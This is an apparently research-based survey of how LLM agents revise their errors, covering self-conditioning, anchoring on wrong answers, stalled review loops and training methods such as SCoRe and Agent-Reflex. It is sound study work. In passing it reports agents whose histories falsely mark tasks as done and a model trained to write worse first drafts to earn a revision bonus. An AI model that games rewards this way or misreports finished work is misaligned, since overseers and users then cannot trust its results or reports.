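Suppose a user forwards an invitation to a workshop in Oslo on "Thursday 05/06" and asks an agent to arrange the trip. The agent has to book a flight and a hotel, update the user's calendar and send the organisers an itinerary. The organisers are American and mean 6 May, but the agent reads the date as 5 June. It books a flight for 4 June and reserves a hotel for two nights.

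The harness now prompts the agent to reflect. In one version of the story, the agent rereads the invitation and notices that 5 June is a Saturday. It works out that the workshop is on 6 May, cancels the hotel, pays a fee to change the flight and completes the last two steps with the right date. This reflection works because the agent checks the plan against a source that the wrong assumption hasn't affected, though the user has still lost the fee.

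In the other version, the agent rereads its own record, sees that the flight and hotel dates match, and concludes that the plan is consistent. At the fourth step it finds an "Oslo workshop" already in the calendar on 6 May and decides it must be a separate event. It adds the June trip and sends the itinerary. The flight, the hotel and the new calendar entry now all seem to support the June date, but all three come from one misreading, and another check of the same kind would find even more agreement.

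### Errors caused by errors in the context

The simplest model of a long task assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability *p* and that one error ruins the whole task. The chance of completing *t* steps is then *p* to the power *t*, and the number of steps *H* at which it falls to a chosen level *s* is:

```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

If its accuracy stays constant, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) started from this calculation, then showed that real models become less accurate as the task goes on.

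The experiment required almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt gave a number for each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount, even to a wrong total, so an earlier error didn't automatically make later turns wrong. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

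A longer transcript could cause this decline even if it contained no mistakes. To separate the effect of length from the effect of errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier replies were all correct, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong replies rose, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. The researchers call this self-conditioning. One likely reason is that language models learn to continue text plausibly, and another error is a plausible continuation of a transcript full of errors.

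Qwen3 models trained to reason at length didn't show the effect in this experiment. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting didn't have the same benefit as this training. Prompts to recheck the previous total had mixed results. Gemma 3 improved in early turns but filled its context sooner, while the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes during the check.

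Removing old turns from the prompt also helped. That is an easy fix for a running total, where only the latest figure matters, but an agent on a longer task may need information at step 80 that it read at step 3.

A later test of reasoning models was less encouraging. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 of them problems accompanied by wrong solutions. The models had to verify each draft before they wrote a new solution. These are average scores, in per cent, on hard problems from four sets of competition maths:

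| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 94 | −2 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 83 | −3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 | 36 | −16 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51 | 18 | −33 |

The four sets contain only 60 problems in total, so the small drops for Gemini and GPT-5 may be noise. The large drops are not, and they include one for a model from the Qwen3 family, which had resisted self-conditioning. The results probably conflict because the tasks differ. A reasoning model can ignore its old answers when it adds a new number to a total, but Cheng and colleagues told the models to examine a wrong solution to the same problem they had to solve.

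Most models still did worse with a wrong draft in the prompt, even when they were told it was wrong. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, the models' new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong draft than attempts written from scratch were. This is a problem for any loop that feeds old drafts back to the model, as Self-Refine does. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refined its own answers, its accuracy fell over the rounds, whereas a majority vote among independent answers became more accurate.

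Evidence from realistic agent tasks is rougher. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures and judged that about 48% on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA (research questions that require tools) resembled self-conditioning. They judged this by looking for repeated mistakes, which can have other causes.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why agents built on small models repeat a tool call right after seeing it fail. It also cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which treating retries as independent overestimated the chance of success within three attempts by 17.4 points. A retry is less likely to succeed if its transcript contains earlier errors than if it starts fresh.

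### Anchoring on an earlier answer

A single wrong answer can mislead a model even when the prompt contains evidence against it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) asked four open-weight models difficult research questions without documents and collected the wrong answers. They then gave each model the question again, followed by its own wrong answer as an earlier reply and passages that contained the right answer. For comparison, they also gave it the question and the same passages without the earlier reply.

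The accuracy of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano fell by 16.1 points, from about 73% to 57%, when the earlier reply confidently stated a wrong answer, beginning with "The answer is". The model got 102 questions wrong that it had otherwise answered correctly, and 18 right that it had otherwise missed. It repeated the wrong answer in 27.5% of cases after the confident reply, but in only 7.5% after a reply that called the answer a best guess.

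The other three models lost two points or less, so the large drop is specific to Nemotron rather than general to search agents. Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b lost more, 32.9 and 12.6 points respectively, when the wrong answer came from a user who was "certain" of it and asked for confirmation. On questions it had previously answered correctly, gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user. The user's message changed the speaker, the wording and the request at once, so social pressure may not be the only cause.

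The researchers then let Nemotron and Qwen3.5 search for themselves, in up to 20 rounds. Each search listed five pages with short previews, and the agent had to open a page to read more. By intervening at different points, Pagadala and colleagues could see where a correction failed. These results come from runs with the wrong earlier answer in the conversation:

| Stage | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
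| Unaided search listed the page with the answer | 31% | 44% |
| The agent opened a decisive source when the page with the answer was listed first | 46% | 36% |
| The agent gave the right answer when the decisive passage was already in its prompt | 35% | 84% |

Both agents often failed to find the source. Even when the harness put the right page at the top of the first results, they failed to open a decisive source in more than half of the runs. So better retrieval may not help the user much. Listing 20 pages per search instead of five raised the share of relevant pages found by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five points either way.

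Having the right passage in the prompt solves the problems of finding and reading it, but the model must still revise its answer and deliver the new one. Nemotron's failure to revise is clearest in the experiment without search. It also failed to deliver an answer in 19 of the 51 runs that began with the decisive passage in the prompt, counting those with and without a wrong earlier answer. In those 19 runs, it kept searching until it ran out of rounds and then returned nothing, even when the harness removed the tools and asked for a final answer. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were right. The scoring program also rejected four right answers because they were in bold type.

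These search results cover only about 25 questions. On a set of 100, with no help from the researchers, Nemotron repeated the wrong answer it had been shown in 21% of runs. Its accuracy was 19% with that answer in the conversation and 13% without it. Anchoring clearly changed which wrong answers Nemotron gave, but it didn't reduce accuracy in every setting.

### Checks that never finish

Nemotron kept searching after it had what it needed. Agents can also get stuck reviewing their own work. In *ReFlect*, Huang (2026) ran a pilot with two models of about 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3 and Qwen2.5, on maths, logic, coding, household planning, finance and questions about scientific papers. After every three steps, the prompt required the model to go through a checklist covering the state of the work, its consistency, assumptions and direction, and what to do next. The model wrote these reviews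 in the same output as its work.

The models' reviews of their own work almost never helped. Huang audited 100 of these reviews and found that 90 were formulaic statements that nothing was wrong. Reflection changed the answer in only one of 120 runs. Repetition loops appeared in 7% of Qwen's runs and 23% of Llama's, and the added text caused a quarter of Llama's runs to hit the length limit. The checklist didn't beat ordinary single-pass reasoning or ReAct in any of the six areas, though each comparison used only ten problems per model.

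A checklist that recurs every three steps has no stopping condition. It adds another review whether or not the last one found anything, and nothing outside the model stops it. The reviews also fill the context with near-identical text. *Feedback That Backfires* cites earlier work that found that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again. Each routine "no issues" can therefore make another more likely, until the model produces little else.

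Huang's remedy was to move the checks into ordinary code outside the model. A version with a structured record of goals, evidence and conflicts scored only 18.7% at best, partly because the models failed to fill in the record. A version that used Python for maths and finance problems reached 28.0%, compared with 15.0% for a single pass. Most of that gain probably came from reliable calculation rather than better reflection.

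### A form that absorbs the correction

In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) tested whether a stricter format would fix vague reviews, using Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. After a failed attempt, the model had to assign its first error to one of five categories and write a correction rule. The categories were looking in the wrong place, missing the link between two facts, inventing a fact, reasoning badly and formatting the answer badly. The software blocked any token that would break the required format, so every review had the correct format.

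Accuracy on 100 questions was 38% with these reviews and 50% with free-text reflection. The model chose "formatting mismatch" in 96 of the 100 first reviews, and in 58 cases it repeated that diagnosis until its attempts ran out. The format check gave it something easy to fix, and it often never got to the error that mattered. On one question, it spent two attempts tidying the format, then identified that it had been looking in the wrong place and found the answer.

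The comparison has several weaknesses. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059), and 11 answers were wrong with free-text reflection but right with the form. Zhou also chose 55 of the questions because free-text reflection had already solved them, which favours that method. Some of the formatting diagnoses may have been correct, because the scoring was strict about surface details. The result is still a reason for caution with small models, especially when a form offers an easy diagnosis.

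### When the record and the world disagree

Deleting an error from an agent's transcript might prevent further errors, but it leaves the effects of earlier actions in place. If a harness removed the June date from the Oslo agent's history, the June hotel booking would still exist, and the agent would no longer have a record of why it was made.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when a harness edits an agent's history without correcting the error in its environment. They used a benchmark where an agent fills the slots of a plan, such as the meals in a week. They froze 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value. They then edited the history, left the wrong value in the plan, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured the share of up to three unfinished or wrong slots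 that held the right value at the end.

| History given to the new model | Slots correct at the end |
| --- | --- |
| The original error | 50.1% |
| The error and a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| The error and a note that gave the correct value | 65.8% |
| A false record that the agent had already entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The last two histories both contained the correct value, but the false record made it look as if there was nothing left to fix. The damage also spread to other slots, which accounted for more of the loss than the slot the record misdescribed. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for this.

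The truthful note shows that a visible error can help more than it hurts when the correction appears beside it. But a deployed harness seldom knows the correct value, and a warning that named the error without correcting it had no clear effect. The note also came from the user, while the false record appeared as the agent's own action, so part of the difference may be due to the note's source.

In a second experiment, after an agent had written to a database, the researchers either kept or reversed the change and had the history report either success or failure. When the change had been reversed, a false report of success cut task completion from 45% to 28%. When the change had been kept, a true report of success raised task completion from 38% to 49%.

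False reports of success also arise when researchers don't insert them. In 393 of the 1,074 runs in which the original agents declared the planning task finished, a value was wrong even though the agent's history recorded it as successfully set. A rollback avoids this mismatch between the history and the environment if it restores both together, but many actions can't be reversed.

### When reflection helps recovery

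The clearest sign that reflection can backfire on long tasks comes from Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*. Their main results compare Qwen3-8B with two methods that add reflection without changing the model's weights. One is Reflexion. The other, ExpeL, collects lessons from many tasks and retrieves similar past attempts. The average scores were:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B alone | With Reflexion | With ExpeL |
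| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VitaBench | 11.4 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| τ²-bench | 26.2 | 34.5 | 33.6 |
| BFCL V4 | 40.4 | 42.7 | 41.7 |
| ACEBench | 54.0 | 64.0 | 44.0 |
| ToolSandbox | 69.1 | 75.4 | 63.0 |

VitaBench, which simulates food delivery, in-store services and travel booking, has the longest tasks of the five benchmarks. Reflexion and ExpeL both did worse on it than the model they were built on, although Reflexion helped on all four other benchmarks and ExpeL helped on two of them.

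Agents can also recover from errors during long tasks. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors made by agents operating computers and websites. The agents recovered without outside correction from 54.8% of the errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% of those on web tasks. Half of the recoveries took at most two steps on the desktop or three on the web, although one took 78. The web records lacked screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some recoveries there.

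Recovering from only some errors did little to help agents complete tasks. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. The tasks with full recovery may have been easier, which could explain part of the difference, but the pattern also makes sense if one remaining error is enough to make a task fail.

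Agents can also retain lessons from their mistakes. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports on an agent that writes down a lesson after it repairs a mistake. On three agent benchmarks, including GAIA and the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, 76.9% of its repairs still worked when it was given the same task again, compared with 52.4% for an agent that simply retried.

Task length alone doesn't explain these differences. On VitaBench's most complex tasks, which combine several services, the score only fell from 1.2% to 1.0% under Reflexion, but it had almost no room to fall. Three-quarters of the overall drop came from the in-store tasks, where the score fell from 24.8% to 11.0%. Each of those tasks involves only one kind of service, and they were the ones Qwen3-8B handled best without Reflexion.

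Dong and colleagues blame unreliable tools. If a tool returns a plausible but wrong result, the model that writes the critique has no evidence that it is wrong. But when they tested the agents with deliberately faulty tool results, Reflexion beat the plain model on both VitaBench (7.8% against 3.3%) and τ²-bench (17.2% against 14.1%). With confusing user messages, Reflexion did worse than the plain model on VitaBench (0.2% against 5.5%) but better on τ²-bench.

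Differences in set-up may account for some of the VitaBench drop, because the researchers took most comparison results from other papers. Reflexion's four VitaBench scores are all whole numbers, as one run of 100 tasks would produce, while the plain model's scores look like averages over several runs.

Model weakness better explains poor recovery in general, but it doesn't explain why the same 8B model gained from Reflexion on four benchmarks and lost on the fifth. On desktop tasks where all the models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. Wrong drafts barely affected GPT-5 but cut GPT-OSS-20B's score by two-thirds. Nemotron and Qwen3.5 are similar in size, at 30 and 35 billion parameters, but a confident wrong answer lowered Nemotron's score by 16 points and didn't lower Qwen3.5's, which suggests that training matters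 as well as size.

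## Training models to revise

If training affects how well a model revises, developers may be able to teach revision directly. The obvious way is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples of mistakes followed by corrections. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) showed why this often fails and proposed an alternative called SCoRe.

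### Why copying corrections falls short

The Google DeepMind researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt problems from MATH twice. Between attempts, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. They turned the results into training examples in two ways. STaR kept only the conversations in which a wrong answer became a correct one. Pair-SFT paired a wrong solution with a correct one for the same problem. Each method also had a version with extra examples in which both answers were correct, to teach the model not to change correct answers.

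| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, extra examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT, extra examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

After STaR training, the model changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Its training examples all began with a wrong answer, so it had not learned to keep a right one. Adding examples that began with a right answer prevented most of these errors but also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. With Pair-SFT, the same addition left the model correcting no wrong answers and changing no right answers to wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues call this pattern behaviour collapse,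 in which the model writes its best first answer and then repeats it with trivial edits or none.

The other problem is that the examples contain the mistakes of whichever model produced them. Even if that was the same model before training, training changes which mistakes it makes. As Pair-SFT went on, the model got better at fixing the old mistakes and worse at fixing its new ones. In a similar experiment on Python programs, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 47.3% of another model's faulty programs before Pair-SFT and 59.8% after it. But when the trained model revised its own programs on HumanEval, its score fell by 1.8 points, whereas the untrained model's rose by 3.0.

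### SCoRe's two stages

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model therefore practises on its current mistakes, but it can still fail to learn to revise, because getting the first answer right and repeating it earns full reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts led to this behaviour. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't grow.

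SCoRe counters this in two stages. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. Leaving out a weaker penalty that applies throughout, training maximises:

```
stage 1:  r₂ − β × (distance of first attempts from the original model's)
stage 2:  r₁ + r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)
```

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. In the first stage, a large *β* keeps the first attempts roughly unchanged, so the model can raise its reward only by improving the second attempts. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. If *α* is 2, the total reward is 2 for two right answers, 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, 0 for two wrong answers, and −1 for a right answer followed by a wrong one.

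Without the first stage, the gain from revision on MATH fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6. Replacing reinforcement learning with STaR in the second stage also cut the gain to 2.2 points and lowered final accuracy to 58.4%.

Training with SCoRe changed the effect of revision on accuracy from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer correct answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The untrained model's loss was also unusually large, perhaps because the prompt hinted at an error. With Self-Refine's prompts, the same model lost only one point.

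A model given the same kind of training on single attempts only is a better comparison. It scored 61.8% on its first try, 2.6 points (13 of 500 problems) below SCoRe's score after two attempts. Revision helped much more on HumanEval. After training on MBPP, the model's first attempts scored slightly below the untrained model's (52.4% against 53.7%), but revision raised its score to 64.6%. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision, so these results don't show whether a third attempt would help.

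### Revision inside a single pass

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers also leads reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 to check their work and backtrack before they answer. A single-pass agent built on such a model may therefore have revised its plan several times before its first action. Adding a revision loop to this agent tests only whether further review helps, so a small gain doesn't mean that the model's earlier revisions were useless.

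Some of this ability predates reasoning training. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then planted an error, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division, and the first model continued as if it had written the error itself. In one problem, a worker's overtime rate was 1.2 times her normal pay, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with the wrong rate, noted that the rate didn't match the problem, and corrected it.

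These are the shares of GSM8K problems that the models got right:

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
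| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Two large models without reasoning training recovered in over 40% of cases, so reasoning training seems to strengthen an existing ability. R1 is also by far the largest model here, but size can't explain why QwQ did better than models twice as big when it continued its own opening. QwQ's score fell sharply when another model had written the opening, perhaps because it starts checking only when the text resembles its usual style.

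The planted errors were probably easier to catch than natural ones, since many contradicted a problem statement that was still in the prompt. A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the model noticed the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes genuine correction from "silent bypass", where a model reaches the right answer without addressing the error. In its experiments, models corrected the planted error in 27% of continuations.

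In normal use, reasoning models seldom change an answer once they have one. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, located every candidate answer in 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight reasoning models. Over 90% of the reflections after a first answer confirmed the current answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. In total, the reasoning after the first answer raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

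Reinforcement learning had little effect on how much models gained from reflecting after a first answer. In two before-and-after comparisons, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the gain from later reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues also varied the share of successful corrections in the fine-tuning data from none to all, and the models became no better at replacing a wrong answer.

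But these figures only cover revision after the first candidate answer. If a model catches a wrong step before giving that answer, the study counts the result as a better first answer. Some of the improvement in first answers may therefore come from better revision.

### Agent-Reflex: learning from tool failures

An agent needs to revise actions as well as answers, often after a tool has failed. Dong and colleagues designed Agent-Reflex, published in October 2026, to train this skill directly. They built 557 simulated services, each with a database, working tools and 60 tasks that software could check. To make the tools fail realistically, they collected 177,700 tool responses from other benchmarks and sorted the 24,510 errors among them into eight types. They then randomly replaced correct responses with such errors.

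Nine models with 4 to 284 billion parameters attempted every task. An analyser compared failed and successful trajectories on the same task and wrote 1,170 short lessons, each linking a bad pattern to a way of recovering. The researchers then used these lessons to generate three kinds of training example:

- For local repair, the harness restores the environment to just before the first wrong step, and the model continues with the lesson in its prompt.
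- For a fresh start, the model gets the lesson and begins the task again.
- For user correction, a simulated user puts the lesson into ordinary words after the mistake, and the model responds.

The researchers trained only on continuations that completed the task. They then deleted the lesson from the prompt, so the model had to learn to recover without it, but kept the user's message because real users send corrections. The failed trajectory could come from another model, but the model being trained wrote the recoveries, which reduces the mismatch that hurt Pair-SFT.

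*Beyond Meta-Reasoning* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps such lessons in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 72.7% to 85.1% when it used the stored lessons together with a monitor and a controller.

The final stage of Agent-Reflex is reinforcement learning on tasks from another collection, EnvScaler, with some attempts in noisy environments and the rest in clean ones. A task reward says little about which of many actions mattered, so the researchers added a second signal. They computed how likely the model was to choose each token of its actions, with and without the relevant lesson in the prompt:

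```
Δ      = log P(token | history + lesson) − log P(token | history)
weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × Δ))
```

Training raises the probability of each token in proportion to its weight, so the tokens that the lesson favours gain most. The weight is never zero, so this term alone would make even bad actions somewhat more likely. The task reward has to lower their probability.

All the methods below use Qwen3-8B. The first three score columns show results without added noise, and the last shows the average on AgentNoiseBench, which adds noise to tool results and user messages.

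| Method | VitaBench | τ²-bench | Average of five benchmarks | With noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 11.4 | 26.2 | 40.2 | 12.3 |
| Reflexion (prompting only) | 6.8 | 34.5 | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| Agent-R (copies corrected trajectories) | 7.3 | 30.6 | 40.1 | 11.2 |
| NoisyAgent (practises with noise) | 15.3 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 25.9 |
| EnvScaler (practises in many environments) | 15.8 | 37.9 | 50.9 | 18.2 |
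| Agent-World (practises in many environments) | 14.5 | 54.6 | 53.6 | not reported |
| Agent-Reflex | 17.5 | 62.1 | 58.6 | 29.1 |

Agent-R, which learns from trajectories rewritten to include a correction, did no better on average than the untrained model. Agent-Reflex gained 18.4 points, but Agent-World gained 13.4 without special training in reflection, so much of what Agent-Reflex learned may be general skill with tools. On τ²-bench, half of Agent-Reflex's gain came from the telecom tasks, where its score rose from 18.0 to 71.9.

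The ablations used the noisy version of τ²-bench, where the full method scored 45.9 and the untrained model 20.2. Removing the local-repair examples lowered the score by 4.6 points, removing the fresh-start examples lowered it by 3.5, and removing the user-correction examples lowered it by 2.9. Removing the lesson-based signal from reinforcement learning lowered it by 2.2. Each part seems to help, but no ablation removed all the reflection examples at once, so their combined effect remains unclear.

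### ReflectPO: learning from natural branches

Li and Cai's method, ReflectPO, uses no artificial failures. It runs an agent several times on the same task and merges identical openings, so that the trajectories form a tree. It then identifies the branch points where later behaviour made the most difference to success. At each one, a stronger model compares a poor branch with a better one and writes a hint. The harness restores the environment to a point late in the poor branch, after the damage, and the agent tries to recover with the hint. ReflectPO also detects loops in which the agent repeats the same actions and gets the same results, and restarts the agent from the end of the loop. As in Agent-Reflex, training removes the hints.

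The tree also shows which actions deserve credit. Suppose eight trajectories reach a branch point and four succeed, for an average reward of 0.5. If four of the eight then query the airline and three of those succeed, their average is 0.75, so the query's credit is 0.25. The credit for a recovery attempt is its own reward minus the reward of the failed trajectory it started from.

Qwen3-8B's combined score on τ²-bench and part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard rose from 39.6 to 45.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for 1.7 points of the gain, credit from the tree for another 1.9, and the recovery attempts for the last 2.1. These scores aren't comparable with Agent-Reflex's because the set-ups differ, and even the untrained model's τ²-bench scores are seven points apart.

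Li and Cai measured how often agents made errors separately from their recovery rate, the share of wrong steps that they later repaired. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced errors but left the recovery rate largely unchanged. ReflectPO reduced errors further and produced a recovery rate 2.5 percentage points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The untrained agent repaired about 19% of its wrong steps, so the agent trained with ReflectPO still leaves most of them unrepaired.

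### Better revision or better first drafts

The gap between a first and second draft can mislead badly when training rewards it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code that reproduces a chart, look at the result and revise the code. They tried several rewards:

| Training | First draft | Second draft | Charts improved | Code repeated |
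| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for the second draft only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| The same, plus a bonus for improvement | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| Shared first drafts, then both drafts | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 21.6% |

With the bonus, the model learned to write terrible first drafts that were easy to improve. This made it look very good at revision, but its final charts were hardly better. SCoRe's bonus creates a similar incentive, since correcting a wrong first answer can earn more reward than giving two right answers. But SCoRe also rewards a right first answer, and its first-attempt accuracy on MATH was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

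The best results came from giving the model one first draft and having it write eight separate revisions. Because all eight start from the same draft, only the quality of the revision can explain differences in their rewards. A second stage then trained the first draft and the revision together. *ManimCode* (2026), which trains a model to revise code for educational animations, takes its drafts from an earlier version of the model, so the reviser can't benefit from making them worse.

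Researchers also need to distinguish improvements to working outputs from repairs to outputs that crashed. Qwen3-VL-8B's chart score rose by 1.5 points on a second pass, but it fell by about one point among charts that had already rendered. On such charts, MM-ReCoder, which was trained to revise, gained 0.3 points, while GPT-4o gained 0.85 without that training. MM-ReCoder's overall score was 84.8 after one revision and 86.5 by the fourth draft, compared with 84.3 for a version trained to write only one draft. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) also looked only at outputs that had already rendered and found that training changed both the first output and the correction.

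Models can learn generation and revision separately to some extent. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) trains them with separate terms in the training objective. Dropping the revision term left first attempts fairly strong but cut the correction rate from 15.0% to 7.2%.

For cases where someone disputes a model's answer, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, split any gain exactly in two. The model and its challenger can each be right or wrong, which gives four situations. If *π* is the share of questions in a situation and *r* is how often the model ends up right there, then:

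```
change in accuracy = Σ (π_new − π_old) × r_old      (better first answers)
                   + Σ π_new × (r_new − r_old)      (better decisions)
```

They retrained SCoRe on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. The first term rose by 0.9 points for Qwen and 1.8 for Gemma, but the second was −1.3 for Qwen and 0.2 for Gemma, so SCoRe didn't help either model judge a challenge. SCoRe trains for a slightly different task, in which a model reviews its own work without an opponent.

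Abbasloo and Cheng trained each model to answer, argue against its answer, judge the argument and answer again. For Qwen, better decisions contributed 11.1 points of a 12.3-point gain. The model kept correct answers when wrongly challenged 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%. But it accepted correct challenges 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%, which is a serious drawback in an agent that depends on users to correct it.

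Some of the trained model's gain thus came from keeping its first answer more often. To test whether this explained the whole gain, the researchers biased untrained Gemma towards its first answers until it switched as rarely as the trained version. The trained version still scored 7.5 points higher against one outside challenger and 4.4 points higher against another, so it had also become better at choosing when to switch.

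### Unseen tools and tasks

The gains often carry over to similar tasks. SCoRe's training on MBPP, for example, also improved results on HumanEval. Agent-Reflex and ReflectPO were trained in synthetic environments and improved on benchmarks with other tools. Abbasloo and Cheng found that Qwen improved on all nine public benchmarks they tested and held up better against challenges from nearly all the outside models.

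AgentNoiseBench is a harder test for Agent-Reflex because the training did not include its disturbances. With faulty tools, the trained agent kept 62% of its normal τ²-bench score, compared with 54% for the untrained model. On VitaBench, the figures were 54% and 29%. With confusing user messages on τ²-bench, however, the trained agent's score fell from 62.1 to 53.4, while the untrained model's stayed at 26.2. The trained agent scored higher in all these conditions, but on τ²-bench most of its advantage under noise reflects its higher score without noise. The percentages are approximate because AgentNoiseBench also uses a stricter scoring rule.

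The choice of training method can matter more on unfamiliar tasks. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) trained a model to propose changes to an agent's harness. On unseen families of reasoning puzzles, supervised fine-tuning barely reduced the share of proposals that failed to run or scored zero, and reinforcement learning produced most of the reduction. Training on sequences of revisions was not consistently better than training on single revisions, and models trained only on single revisions could still improve a harness over several rounds.

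## Deciding when to revise, stop or ask for help

Most of SCoRe's improvement came from not changing correct answers. A harness can try to do the same without training by deciding, for each draft, whether to request a revision. It can also end the loop, pass the task to another model or ask the user a question. In Nelson and Narens's terms, these are all forms of control, and their quality is limited by the quality of the monitoring that informs them.

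### What a revision is worth

A revision is worth making if the errors it is likely to repair outweigh the errors it is likely to introduce plus the extra computation. Zhang wrote this as a formula for a gate, a rule that determines case by case whether the model revises:

```
value = P(revise, and wrong → right)
        − λ × P(revise, and right → wrong)
        − η × (average computation spent on revising)
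```

Keeping every first answer has a value of zero. The weight λ (lambda) is the number of wrong answers that revision must correct to make up for one correct answer it makes wrong, and η (eta) sets the penalty for computation. The formula reduces to the accuracy identity when λ is 1, η is 0 and the model revises every answer.

OLMo-3.1-32B, whose revisions repaired 96 of its 3,270 BoolQ answers and spoiled 40, shows how much the weight matters. If a harmful change counts three times as much as a repair, its gain of 1.7 points becomes a loss:

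```
(96 − 3 × 40) / 3,270 = −24 / 3,270 = −0.7 points
```

The same revisions now do more harm than good, even ignoring the computation they use. The break-even weight is 96/40, or 2.4. A weight above 1 makes sense when the change itself does damage, as when an agent cancels a correct booking and pays a fee. Zhang's experiments cover only the simplest case, which uses equal weights and ignores computation.

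The reasoning behind the formula is older than language models. In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in what the agent eventually does, minus the loss from the time spent thinking. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of one of the book's chapters, says an agent should skip computations that take more time than they are worth and computations that can't make a difference. A review that always ends with the same answer is of the second kind.

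An ideal reasoner switches answers only when its evidence favours the new one, so it never expects further thought to make its answer worse. A language model, however, can reason its way from a right answer to a wrong one, so the expected value of a revision can be negative even before accounting for the time and computation it takes.

### Why doubt is a poor trigger

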